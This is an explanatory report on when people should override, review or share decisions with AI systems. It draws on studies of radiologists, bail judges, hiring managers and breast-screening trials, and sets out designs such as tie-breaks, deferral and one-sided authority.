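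- *Type of task.* In 2024, the pair lost ground when people chose among set options (−0.27) and seemed to gain when they created something (0.19), although the gain alone was not statistically significant. Accepting or rejecting a recommendation is a choice among set options.
- *Division of labour.* In 2026, results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, but only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance.

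These findings do not prove cause and effect. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the results exploratory. The 2026 analysis also found that people benefited more when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis found no effect from explanations.

The older analysis may be the closer match for someone setting up a scan reader or a risk score. A person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input in more than 95% of its systems, and about 85% of its effect sizes concerned decisions. The 2026 analysis excludes simple predictive models and covers only peer-reviewed work, so many of its experiments probably used AI well behind current systems.

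AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, including searching for papers, screening them and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage. They also had a model from a different company review samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are reassuring but small. Two models can also make the same mistake, and there was no independent set of correct answers to compare their decisions with.

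### When a person can add accuracy

A person can improve on an AI if she has information the AI lacks, if the two make different errors, and if she combines its answer sensibly with her own. Organisations usually think about her knowledge, but how she combines the two answers is harder to see, and combining them badly can cancel everything her knowledge contributes.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects mathematically. The benefit a person gets from an AI equals the value of the new information it gives her, minus the loss from using that information badly. If the loss is larger, she would have done better without the AI.

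In their example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Among 100,000 patients, the doctor flags 70 of the 100 who are ill and 999 who are healthy, so a patient she flags has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the AI works from separate evidence, they both flag 49 ill patients and about 10 healthy ones, so a patient flagged by both has an 83% chance of being ill, which is high enough to act on.

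Now suppose both are reacting to the same shadow on the same scan. In the extreme case they flag exactly the same people, and the second flag adds nothing. The chance of disease is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the AI's flag as an independent second opinion will think it is 83%. Treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent is called *correlation neglect*.

The full model imagines a pool of clues about a case. The person has some of them and the AI has some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Three further quantities measure how much evidence there is: τ₀ for what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's clues and τ_A for the AI's. With T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the expected squared errors are

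- person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- person with AI, neglecting the overlap: 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T²

The last term is the penalty for overlap. It disappears when λ is zero, because the evidence is then independent. The table, in which lower figures are better, shows a case where τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the person already has two thirds of the AI's clues.

| Strength of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Together, neglecting overlap | Together, combined perfectly |
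|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the person's | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| Equal to the person's | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 times the person's | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

A weak AI makes the person's decisions slightly worse, because she counts her own clues twice and learns little that is new. If the AI is as good as she is, its help lets her decide better than either would alone. Once the AI is clearly better, it should decide alone unless she can combine the evidence almost perfectly, and even then she adds very little.

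The width of that middle range depends on the overlap. If the person already has less than half of the AI's information, even a weak AI helps her. With the values in the table, the range disappears when the overlap is above three quarters, and the better of the two should decide alone. The overlap is also a reason not to treat the bird result as a rule, because a person who is better than the AI gains from it only if it gives her enough new information.

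Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, as long as the AI draws on the same kinds of data. They conclude that the AI alone will eventually do best if people don't get better at using it. Their assumptions include that the person ignores the overlap completely and never learns. If she learned to discount what the AI had only repeated, the range in which the pair does best would widen. Developers could also train the AI to predict what people miss, which might help more than improving its overall accuracy again.

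### Radiologists who saw the AI's answer

The best evidence that experts are bad at combining AI predictions with their own judgment comes from chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; first version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read past cases. The radiologists saw each X-ray either alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some read the same cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings.

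Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer on each case.

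The average hid both gains and losses. The AI helped when it confidently predicted that a condition was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure but hurt those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled a condition out.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent of what they had already seen in the X-ray. The second error can push an estimate in the wrong direction. For example, a radiologist is checking for a condition that 10% of patients have, and the X-ray looks suspicious to her. The AI puts the probability at 30%, and because that is above 10%, she raises her estimate. But the AI would normally give a much higher figure for an X-ray that looked that suspicious, so she should lower her estimate instead.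 In about 22% of readings, treating the AI's evidence as independent shifted the estimate in the opposite direction from the correct adjustment, and in those readings the AI's help made the radiologists less accurate.

The radiologists did have something to contribute, because they saw the clinical history and the AI didn't. The history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' answer. A perfect combination of their judgement and the AI's would have scored 0.88, slightly better than the AI's 0.85 alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

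Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, counting both errors and the cost of a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should handle about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's answer.

Those proportions apply to a 2019 academic model and would differ for a current one. The radiologists also had only brief training with the model, including 50 example cases, and months of use with feedback might have taught them to discount it properly. The effects also varied, and 48% of the radiologists improved. Still, the experiment shows that combining a highly accurate AI with an expert who has useful extra knowledge can fail to produce a better decision.

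### What overrides do in the field

Real workplaces offer a different test. If people override an AI because they know something it doesn't, their overrides should improve results.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and 62 judges made the decisions. By law, the judges could consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. They overrode 18% of all recommendations and more than half of the recommendations to detain.

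The result is hard to measure because nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) solved this by using the court's rota, which assigned similar defendants to judges almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the later conduct of those defendants shows how risky the whole group was. The researchers then estimated how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge. Holding the share constant keeps lenient judges from looking unskilled merely because they release more people.

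About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. An estimated 69% did worse than a rule that released the same number of people at random, although that figure has a wide margin of error. Overall, the overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, so their override rate would not have identified them. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after another defendant committed a serious violent offence while on release. Both groups used information that the algorithm lacked, but it did not improve most judges' decisions.

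This result may not apply to people with more private knowledge, such as a doctor who examines her patient, because the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The study also has no judges working without the algorithm, so it can't show whether the algorithm improved their decisions. But it is unusually good evidence on overrides, because the judges had one legal aim and the researchers could measure it. The *Review of Economic Studies* has since accepted the paper, and in that version Angelova and colleagues report the same shares of judges who did better and worse than the algorithm.

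Hiring managers did no better. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) followed 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into three groups, and managers could hire whom they liked. According to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, people hired with the test stayed about 15% longer in the job. Among managers who faced similar applicants, those who went against the test more often ended up with worse hires. But the study mainly measured length of stay, and managers may reasonably have wanted something else, such as skill with customers.

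The best-known evidence in favour of overrides comes from child protection. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A risk score guided their decisions, but a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. The screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

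This is consistent with the bail study, because the screeners resisted scores that a fault had corrupted, while the judges overrode an algorithm that was working as intended. People may be poor at improving an algorithm's ordinary recommendations but still useful when it malfunctions. A comparison on test data without such faults would miss that benefit. However, the child-protection study doesn't show that the screeners' decisions were better overall than a correctly working score would have been.

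All three studies use data from 2020 or earlier and simpler systems than those now on sale. The newer pooled experiments agree with the bail and hiring results, but they measure people in experiments. Each service has to test for itself whether overrides of current AI help, ideally with a randomised trial.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

An organisation may have good reasons to leave the decision with a person, even if an AI would make fewer errors alone. Four reasons are common, and each is weaker in practice than it sounds.

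*Accountability.* Someone who is harmed by a decision should be able to find a person who answers for it. But a person can take the blame without having had much control, and may use the recommendation as cover. Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even though the underlying risk predictions had not changed. Albright interprets this to mean that a mistake had milder consequences for a judge who could point to the recommendation.

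More pressure on the person may not help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain, but misconduct by defendants barely changed. According to *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, people responsible for a decision feel they ought to contribute something, so they change recommendations they should have left alone.

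*Contestability* means that the person affected can challenge a decision and get it changed. A claimant whose insurer refuses to pay may want to explain a circumstance that the claim form didn't cover. Someone must have the power to reconsider, but that person need not have made the original decision. An insurer could let the AI settle routine claims and assign its staff to appeals. Having a person decide also doesn't guarantee that the person affected is heard first. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided before the defendant appeared, and then announced the result in a hearing of under five minutes. The case for having a person make the original decision is strongest where an appeal would come too late, as it might after a child is removed from home or an army bombs a building.

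*Value choices* are a different kind of reason to give a person the final say, because accuracy can't settle them. A judge passing sentence may weigh punishment against rehabilitation, and a tool that predicts reoffending covers only part of that. Angelova and colleagues say that their own method doesn't suit decisions with several legitimate aims. The objection is that leaving values to individuals makes the outcome depend on who is on duty. The bail judges in their study all saw similar defendants, yet release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. A legislature or a board could set the trade-off openly for everyone, which works when it can foresee the considerations that matter. When it can't, someone has to weigh them in the individual case, before the AI's framing determines her answer. The analysts in the farming trial formally had that authority, but they mostly took the side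 that a coin flip had assigned to their AI agent.

*Protection against one shared error* matters most when many organisations use the same system. If a software update causes an AI to miss one kind of tumour, the AI will miss it at the same time in every hospital that uses the system. Radiologists also make mistakes, but they make different ones, and their disagreements can reveal a problem. The child-protection screeners gave some of this protection. But once people have all seen the same recommendation, their mistakes are no longer independent. A hospital might get more protection from having radiologists read a random sample of scans without the AI than from having them approve each of its answers.

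### A procedure for deciding

1. Name the decision and ask whether anyone will learn the correct answer. If nobody will, accuracy can't settle who should decide, so go to step 4.
2. Compare the person alone, the AI alone and both together on the same cases, with the information each would really have. Weight the errors by how much harm they do, and include some cases with faulty data.
3. If the pair does best, give the person the final say. If the person alone does best, don't show her the recommendation. If the AI alone does best, find out whether she rejects good advice, accepts bad advice or knows nothing the AI doesn't. Better design may help with the first two.
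4. If the AI alone still does best, or no correct answer exists, write down which other reason justifies a person's authority. Check that she has the time, information and power to serve that purpose, and that an appeal, a published rule or a sample of independent checks wouldn't serve it better.
5. State the price. In the 1,000-case example, keeping the person in charge cost 52 correct answers. Whoever approves the arrangement should see that figure beside the reason for accepting it.
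6. Repeat the comparison whenever the AI, the staff or the kind of case changes. An improved AI can turn a person who used to add accuracy into one who reduces it.

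## Dividing cases and authority between AI and people

Comparisons of a person, an AI and the two together usually test only one way of combining them, in which a single person sees the AI's answer and then decides. An organisation can also have the person and the AI judge each case separately, send each case to whichever is likely to handle it better, or let the AI make only one kind of final decision, such as approving cases but not rejecting them.

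| Design | Who sees what | Who settles the case | Human work | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advised person | She sees the case and the AI's answer | She does | One opinion per case | She rejects good advice or accepts bad advice |
| Tie-break | A person and the AI judge separately, and a second person judges the disagreements | The first person and the AI if they agree, otherwise the second person | One opinion per case, plus one per disagreement | The second person makes the same mistake as the AI |
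| AI as second reader | A person and the AI each read every case, and arbitrators see the disputed ones | The two readers if they agree, otherwise the arbitrators | One reading per case, plus arbitration | The arbitrators overrule the AI when it is right |
| Deferral | The AI sees every case, and a person sees those it passes on | The AI or the person, depending on the case | Only the cases passed on | The AI is confident and wrong, and nobody looks |
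| One-sided authority | The AI sees every case, and a person sees those it doesn't approve | The AI may approve, but only a person may refuse | Only the cases not approved | Wrong approvals go through unseen |

Having the AI advise one person is the easiest design to introduce, because staff keep their old job and get one more thing to look at. But the person judging the advice has often already made up her mind. In the 1,000-case example, the advised radiologist got 748 cases right, while the AI got 800.

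### Two separate judgements and a tie-breaker

In *Beyond AI advice*, the study that supplied the switching and keeping rates for that example, Berger and colleagues tested an alternative they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If their answers match, that answer is final. If they differ, a second person judges the case afresh and makes the final decision. Neither person receives advice, so they don't have to decide whether to trust it.

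The study used 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. These people included dermatologists looking at skin lesions, endoscopists classifying growths in the bowel, and online workers judging hotel reviews, deepfake videos and the chance that an offender would be rearrested. The tie-break was more accurate than the advised person in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

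This arrangement requires an extra opinion whenever the first person and the AI disagree. Berger and colleagues report that this happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, although the figure for expert endoscopists in their cost table is 20%.

Tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, compared with 34% for advised people. But they rejected only 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 80% for advised people. A case that misleads the AI often misleads a person seeing it for the first time. The tie-break therefore did 10.4 points better than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

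Applied to the 1,000 cases, the rates give this result:

| Before any disagreement is settled | Cases | Right with one advised person | Right with a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Only the AI right | 200 | 68 | 142 |
| Only the person right | 100 | 80 | 47 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 748 | 789 |

The hospital pays for 300 extra opinions and gets 41 more right answers than it got from the advised radiologist, or about one more for every seven opinions. It would get even more right answers, 800 in total, if it used the AI's answers unchanged.

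Little of the gain comes from being better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 18 points, compared with 14 for the advised radiologist. The bigger change is that tie-breakers sided with the AI more often, in 195 of the 300 disagreements, compared with 88 for the advised radiologist. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would have produced 750 right answers on average, two more than the advised radiologist got.

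The AI loses a case under this design only when two people separately reject its answer. Let *p* be the accuracy of each person and *q* the accuracy of the AI. If all three make unrelated errors, the tie-break beats the AI alone when

p² × (1 − q) > (1 − p)² × q.

The left side is the chance that two people are right and outvote a wrong AI, and the right side is the chance that they are wrong and outvote a right one. If each person is right in 70% of cases, the AI is right in 80%, and their errors are independent, the two sides are 0.098 and 0.072, and the tie-break would score 826 out of 1,000. The example gives only 789 because the errors overlap. Once the AI is right in more than about 84% of cases, two people who are right in 70% will lower its score even if all the errors are independent.

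Berger and colleagues computed the tie-break's results by pairing judgements that people had already made without AI, rather than running it live. In live use, a tie-breaker might know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed on every case she sees, which could make her slower or more careful. A first reader who knows that someone else will settle any disagreement may take less care. The comparison also slightly favours the tie-break, because it uses 20 to 49% more human opinions than having one person decide with AI advice.

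A service that already pays for several opinions has more to gain. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper on the same tie-break design, found that it was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote among people and needed 28 to 44% fewer human choices.

Who breaks the ties also makes a large difference. In five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, a middling performer did 9.7 points better with a strong performer breaking the ties than with AI advice. With a weak tie-breaker, they did 3.3 points worse than with AI advice. Since most cases never reach the tie-breaker, a hospital could have its scarcest experts break ties and leave the first reading to junior staff. The design doesn't work if nobody is good at the task. The tie-break did better than AI advice that came with an explanation or other help in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in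 three, all on hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time.

### AI as the second reader

In European breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and further readers arbitrate if they disagree. Replacing one of the radiologists with AI produces something close to the tie-break, except that arbitrators can usually see what the earlier readers marked. The AI's opinion may therefore influence the arbitrators, which it couldn't do with Berger and colleagues' tie-breakers.

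Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, with past mammograms from 50,000 women at two centres of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases in their usual way. With AI as the second reader, the final decisions were no worse than those of two human readers, within a margin of 5%, and took less human work. A small loss of accuracy is still possible within that margin. Arbitration corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but an arbitrator can also dismiss a cancer that only the AI has noticed. A hospital should therefore count both the false alarms that arbitrators correct and the correct flags they overrule.

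Swedish research led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute also found that one radiologist plus an independent AI performed about as well as two radiologists, with fewer false positives. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the AI alone also performed about as well as two radiologists. Keeping one radiologist therefore needs its own justification, such as protection against software faults.

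The cost argument supports the same conclusion. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme* modelled 100,000 women invited to screening at age 50. Replacing one reader with AI was cost-effective, and replacing both was probably the most cost-effective option. Keeping two readers and adding AI gave the largest health gain per woman, but not enough to justify the expense. Replacing both readers would save about £26 million a year in a programme that costs nearly £200 million. This modest saving may not be worth giving up human reading entirely, particularly since the researchers expect the gains in accuracy to shrink in routine use.

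### Deferral: the AI settles some cases and passes on the rest

Under deferral, the AI decides the cases it is likely to get right, without human review, and passes the rest to a person, who makes the final decision. The person may or may not see the AI's answer first. The division of chest X-rays that Agarwal and colleagues calculated is an example.

The rule compares two costs for each case. The AI should pass a case on when

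expected cost of the AI's error > expected cost of the person's error + cost of the person's time.

The expected cost of an error is its probability multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose a wrong decision on a small insurance claim costs £400 on average, and a claims handler gets 8% of such claims wrong and spends £12 worth of time on each. Passing a claim to her costs £32 in expected errors plus £12 in time, or £44. The AI should keep any claim where its chance of error is below 11%, because 11% of £400 is £44. It would therefore settle a claim with a 5% chance of error, where the expected cost is £20, and pass the handler one with a 20% chance, where the expected cost of keeping it is £80.

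Now suppose a claim depends on an engineer's report, and the handler gets a quarter of such claims wrong. Passing it on costs £100 plus £12. An AI with a 20% chance of error should keep this claim, because the handler is more likely to get it wrong. A plain confidence threshold would send the claim to her because the AI is far from certain.

In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained an AI with information about how well the person receiving its cases performed. The AI could then pass on the cases that person handled well, rather than just the ones it found hard. In tests with simulated decision-makers, this made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both, even when the person was badly biased.

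Two years later, Mozannar and Sontag trained the AI with "ask the person" as one of its possible answers. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this method learns the best rule, which is to pass a case on when the person is more likely than the AI to be right. In *Who Should Predict?* (2023), Mozannar and other colleagues showed that such methods can still divide cases poorly when the model is simple, even if a perfect division exists.

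Deferral has since moved closer to practice. In a 2023 study, Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC, a deferral system from Google, on recorded mammograms from a UK screening programme. Compared with double reading with arbitration, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives and reduced clinicians' work by 66%, with the same rate of missed cancers.

In the scar-tissue version of the 1,000-case example, deferral would mean sending patients with scar tissue to the radiologist and letting the AI decide the rest. The hospital would then reach the benchmark of 820 right answers, more than with the advised radiologist, the tie-breaker or the AI alone. The radiologist would need no advice, because the hospital would have worked out in advance which cases she judges better than the AI.

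To find such a clue, the organisation needs both the person's own answers and the correct answers for many past cases, and has to collect them again when the staff or the software changes. The tie-break needs no training data, so an organisation with few records may prefer it, even though it uses more of people's time.

Deferral typically fails when the AI is confident but wrong. If it settles 800 cases and gets 3% of them wrong, 24 errors go out without anyone having seen the case. Having people review a random sample of the settled cases shows how often this happens. Deferral also leaves people with an unusual mix of cases. A handler who was wrong on 8% of ordinary claims may do worse on a day of only difficult ones, and the insurer would then have to recalculate its threshold.

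Some organisations let the person choose which cases to hand to the AI. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 participants played farmers who predicted how much water two invented crops would need. They had a useful rule of thumb for one crop and had to learn about the other from experience. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI.

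Participants let the AI's errors on one crop affect how much they delegated on the other, though it would have been sensible to judge it separately on each. When the AI made systematic errors on the difficult crop, people delegated less on the easy one, even though its predictions there were the best available. Errors on the easy crop could instead make people delegate more on the difficult one. The tasks were artificial and the participants were not experts, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a hospital that lets radiologists choose which scans to delegate should check whether one memorable mistake is keeping them from using the software for an unrelated task.

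### Sweden's mammography trial

The largest randomised test with published results combines several of these designs. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, known as MASAI, the software chose how many radiologists would read each mammogram and also advised them. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to this arrangement or to standard reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the workflow in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*:

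1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each level.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9. Two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks at first, and radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of their reading.
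4. A radiologist either cleared the woman or recalled her for more tests. She could also refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists, who decided together.

The software never cleared or recalled anyone by itself, but it determined who got a second human opinion without needing anyone's approval. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, the radiologists made the final decision but had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

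Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, and many are cancers that the screening missed. The table combines the final results with figures from the earlier paper and the interval-cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

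| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% less reading and screening found 29% more cancers. The group had 83 more recalls, of which 76 correspond to extra cancers, leaving seven more false alarms.

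The trial didn't prove that the AI arrangement reduced interval cancers, although Lund University reported fewer missed cancers in its headline. There were 82 interval cancers with the AI arrangement and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement was not more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did.

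Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer surfaced in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and chance may account for some. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them exposed her to unnecessary treatment and inflated the sensitivity figure. Hernström and colleagues give reasons for optimism, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and there was no increase in the least aggressive type of early, non-invasive cancer. Results from the next round of screening would help settle the question.

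MASAI compared a package of AI scores, marks and allocation of readers with standard reading by two radiologists. It had no group with one radiologist working without AI or with the AI alone, so it can't show whether the two together do better than either alone, or which part of the package helped most. The setting was also favourable, because all but two of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms and all the images came from one manufacturer's equipment. A less experienced reader who sees a low score before opening the image may examine it less carefully, and nine in ten examinations are assigned to only one reader.

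The software failed to analyse 342 examinations in the trial, and those women got the standard two readers, a fallback worth copying. A service that had already cut its staff by 44% might find it harder to provide two readers if the software failed for a week.

A larger trial, EDITH, may show which division of work is better. England launched it in November 2026, and according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and has £10 million in funding. Xinhua reports that at least one radiologist will still read every image. The University of Warwick (2026) tells participants that the trial has three groups. Researchers will compare the cost of two human readers with that of AI as the second reader and AI for triage, according to the trial registry ISRCTN. The trial will randomise whole clinic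 days rather than individual women, which should make it easier for staff to stick to one procedure at a time.

### The AI may approve, but only a person may refuse

One-sided authority suits decisions where one kind of error is much worse for the person affected. An insurer might let its AI pay claims but allow only a person to refuse them. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a physician or another qualified professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care because it is not medically necessary. An AI agent that may read files but needs permission to delete them works under a similar rule.

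This protects claimants only if the person treats the referred cases with an open mind. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims and should refuse 60 of them. The AI approves 850, including 10 that it shouldn't have. The handler gets the other 150, of which 100 are valid. She may take a referral as a recommendation to refuse, because the AI approved all the others. Telling her that two thirds of the claims in her queue are valid might help. The insurer should also check the approved claims from time to time, since nobody will complain about the 10 wrong approvals and fraudsters may learn what the AI lets through. Valid claims with unusual circumstances will tend to wait longest, so the insurer has to count delay as a harm too.

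The organisation has to decide which wrong answer does more harm, and it isn't always the refusal. In cancer screening, a wrong all-clear is usually worse than an unnecessary recall. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set level, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could add a case to the conference but couldn't remove one or recall a woman by itself. A false alarm from the AI therefore took some staff time, and a woman whose cancer it missed was no worse off than without it, because two radiologists had still read her images.

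### An AI that interviews patients under supervision

Authority can also be divided by stage of the work. In a 2025 study from Google, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text. It may ask about symptoms and history but may not give individual medical advice. After the interview, it writes a summary for a physician, with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan. The physician reviews and edits these later, and decides what the patient is told.

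The researchers compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians working under the same restrictions. Actors played the patients. The AI took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans. After a supervising physician's review, the final decisions were also better when the AI had done the interview. The review took less time than physicians had spent on a full consultation in earlier research.

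Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the test probably underestimated the clinicians. Clinicians don't normally interview by text or withhold advice during a consultation, whereas the developers had built the AI to do both. So the study is stronger evidence that the arrangement is workable than that the AI outperforms clinicians in their usual practice.

The physician in this design has all the formal authority over advice, but nearly everything she knows about the patient comes from an interview the AI conducted. If the AI never asked about chest pain, she may have no reason to suspect that the summary is incomplete. She could read the full transcript, which would use up some of the time saved, or speak to a random sample of patients herself. A clinic would have to score the AI's draft before and after her changes to find out what her review adds.

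## Why people accept wrong recommendations

Every arrangement in which a person reviews the AI's answers relies on that person to reject the wrong ones. In the experiment with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, even experienced radiologists often failed to do so.

### Checking takes effort

People can accept a recommendation and move straight to the next case, but to check it they have to open the earlier scans or reread the notes. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who concluded that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they already have. The article also describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. A doctor can check that diagnosis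 against the heart tracing, but this takes time.

People also defer more to AI when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education and generative AI. So they may check its answers least in difficult cases, where the organisation most wants a second judgement.

Skipping a check can seem sensible to the person doing the work. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always reveals an error. If the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, a reviewer spends an average of 20 minutes checking for each error she finds. If it is wrong in one case out of 100, she spends 200 minutes. Finding that error may be worth far more to a patient than three hours of her time, but she sees 99 out of 100 checks change nothing.

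Disagreeing with a recommendation can also put the person deciding at legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that these doctors are more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

### Reliable advice makes people less watchful

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions in the mammogram experiment were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

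| Radiologists | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns includes the benefit of good suggestions as well as the harm of bad ones, so it overstates the harm. The experiment also had no version in which the software made mistakes from the start, so it can't show that the ten correct suggestions made the radiologists less careful. The software was simulated, with an error rate of 30% after the opening run. A hospital would hope to buy more accurate software, but radiologists using it might be even less prepared for an error.

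A more recent randomised study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested what happens when a reliable system gets worse. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then cut its reliability from 90% to 60%, to 50% and finally to 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% (summarised in Neely, 2026, *A human in the loop is not a control*).

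In the final block, anyone who accepted every answer would have scored zero. The physicians rejected most of the wrong answers, but few concluded that the system had failed. Six of the 48 (12.5%) volunteered that it had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. It seems that many physicians corrected individual errors without noticing the pattern.

One group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing. This did not improve their performance, and in the final block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With so few participants, some of that difference may be chance, but the result does not support the idea that answering first is enough for physicians to notice that an AI is broken.

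The fall in accuracy may not be entirely due to over-reliance. In the final block the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which could have made the sounds harder to classify even without advice. Neely also points out that 38% of the participants were still in training and that the failure was much more abrupt than most failures are in practice. A gradual decline would presumably be harder to notice.

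### The recommendation becomes the starting point

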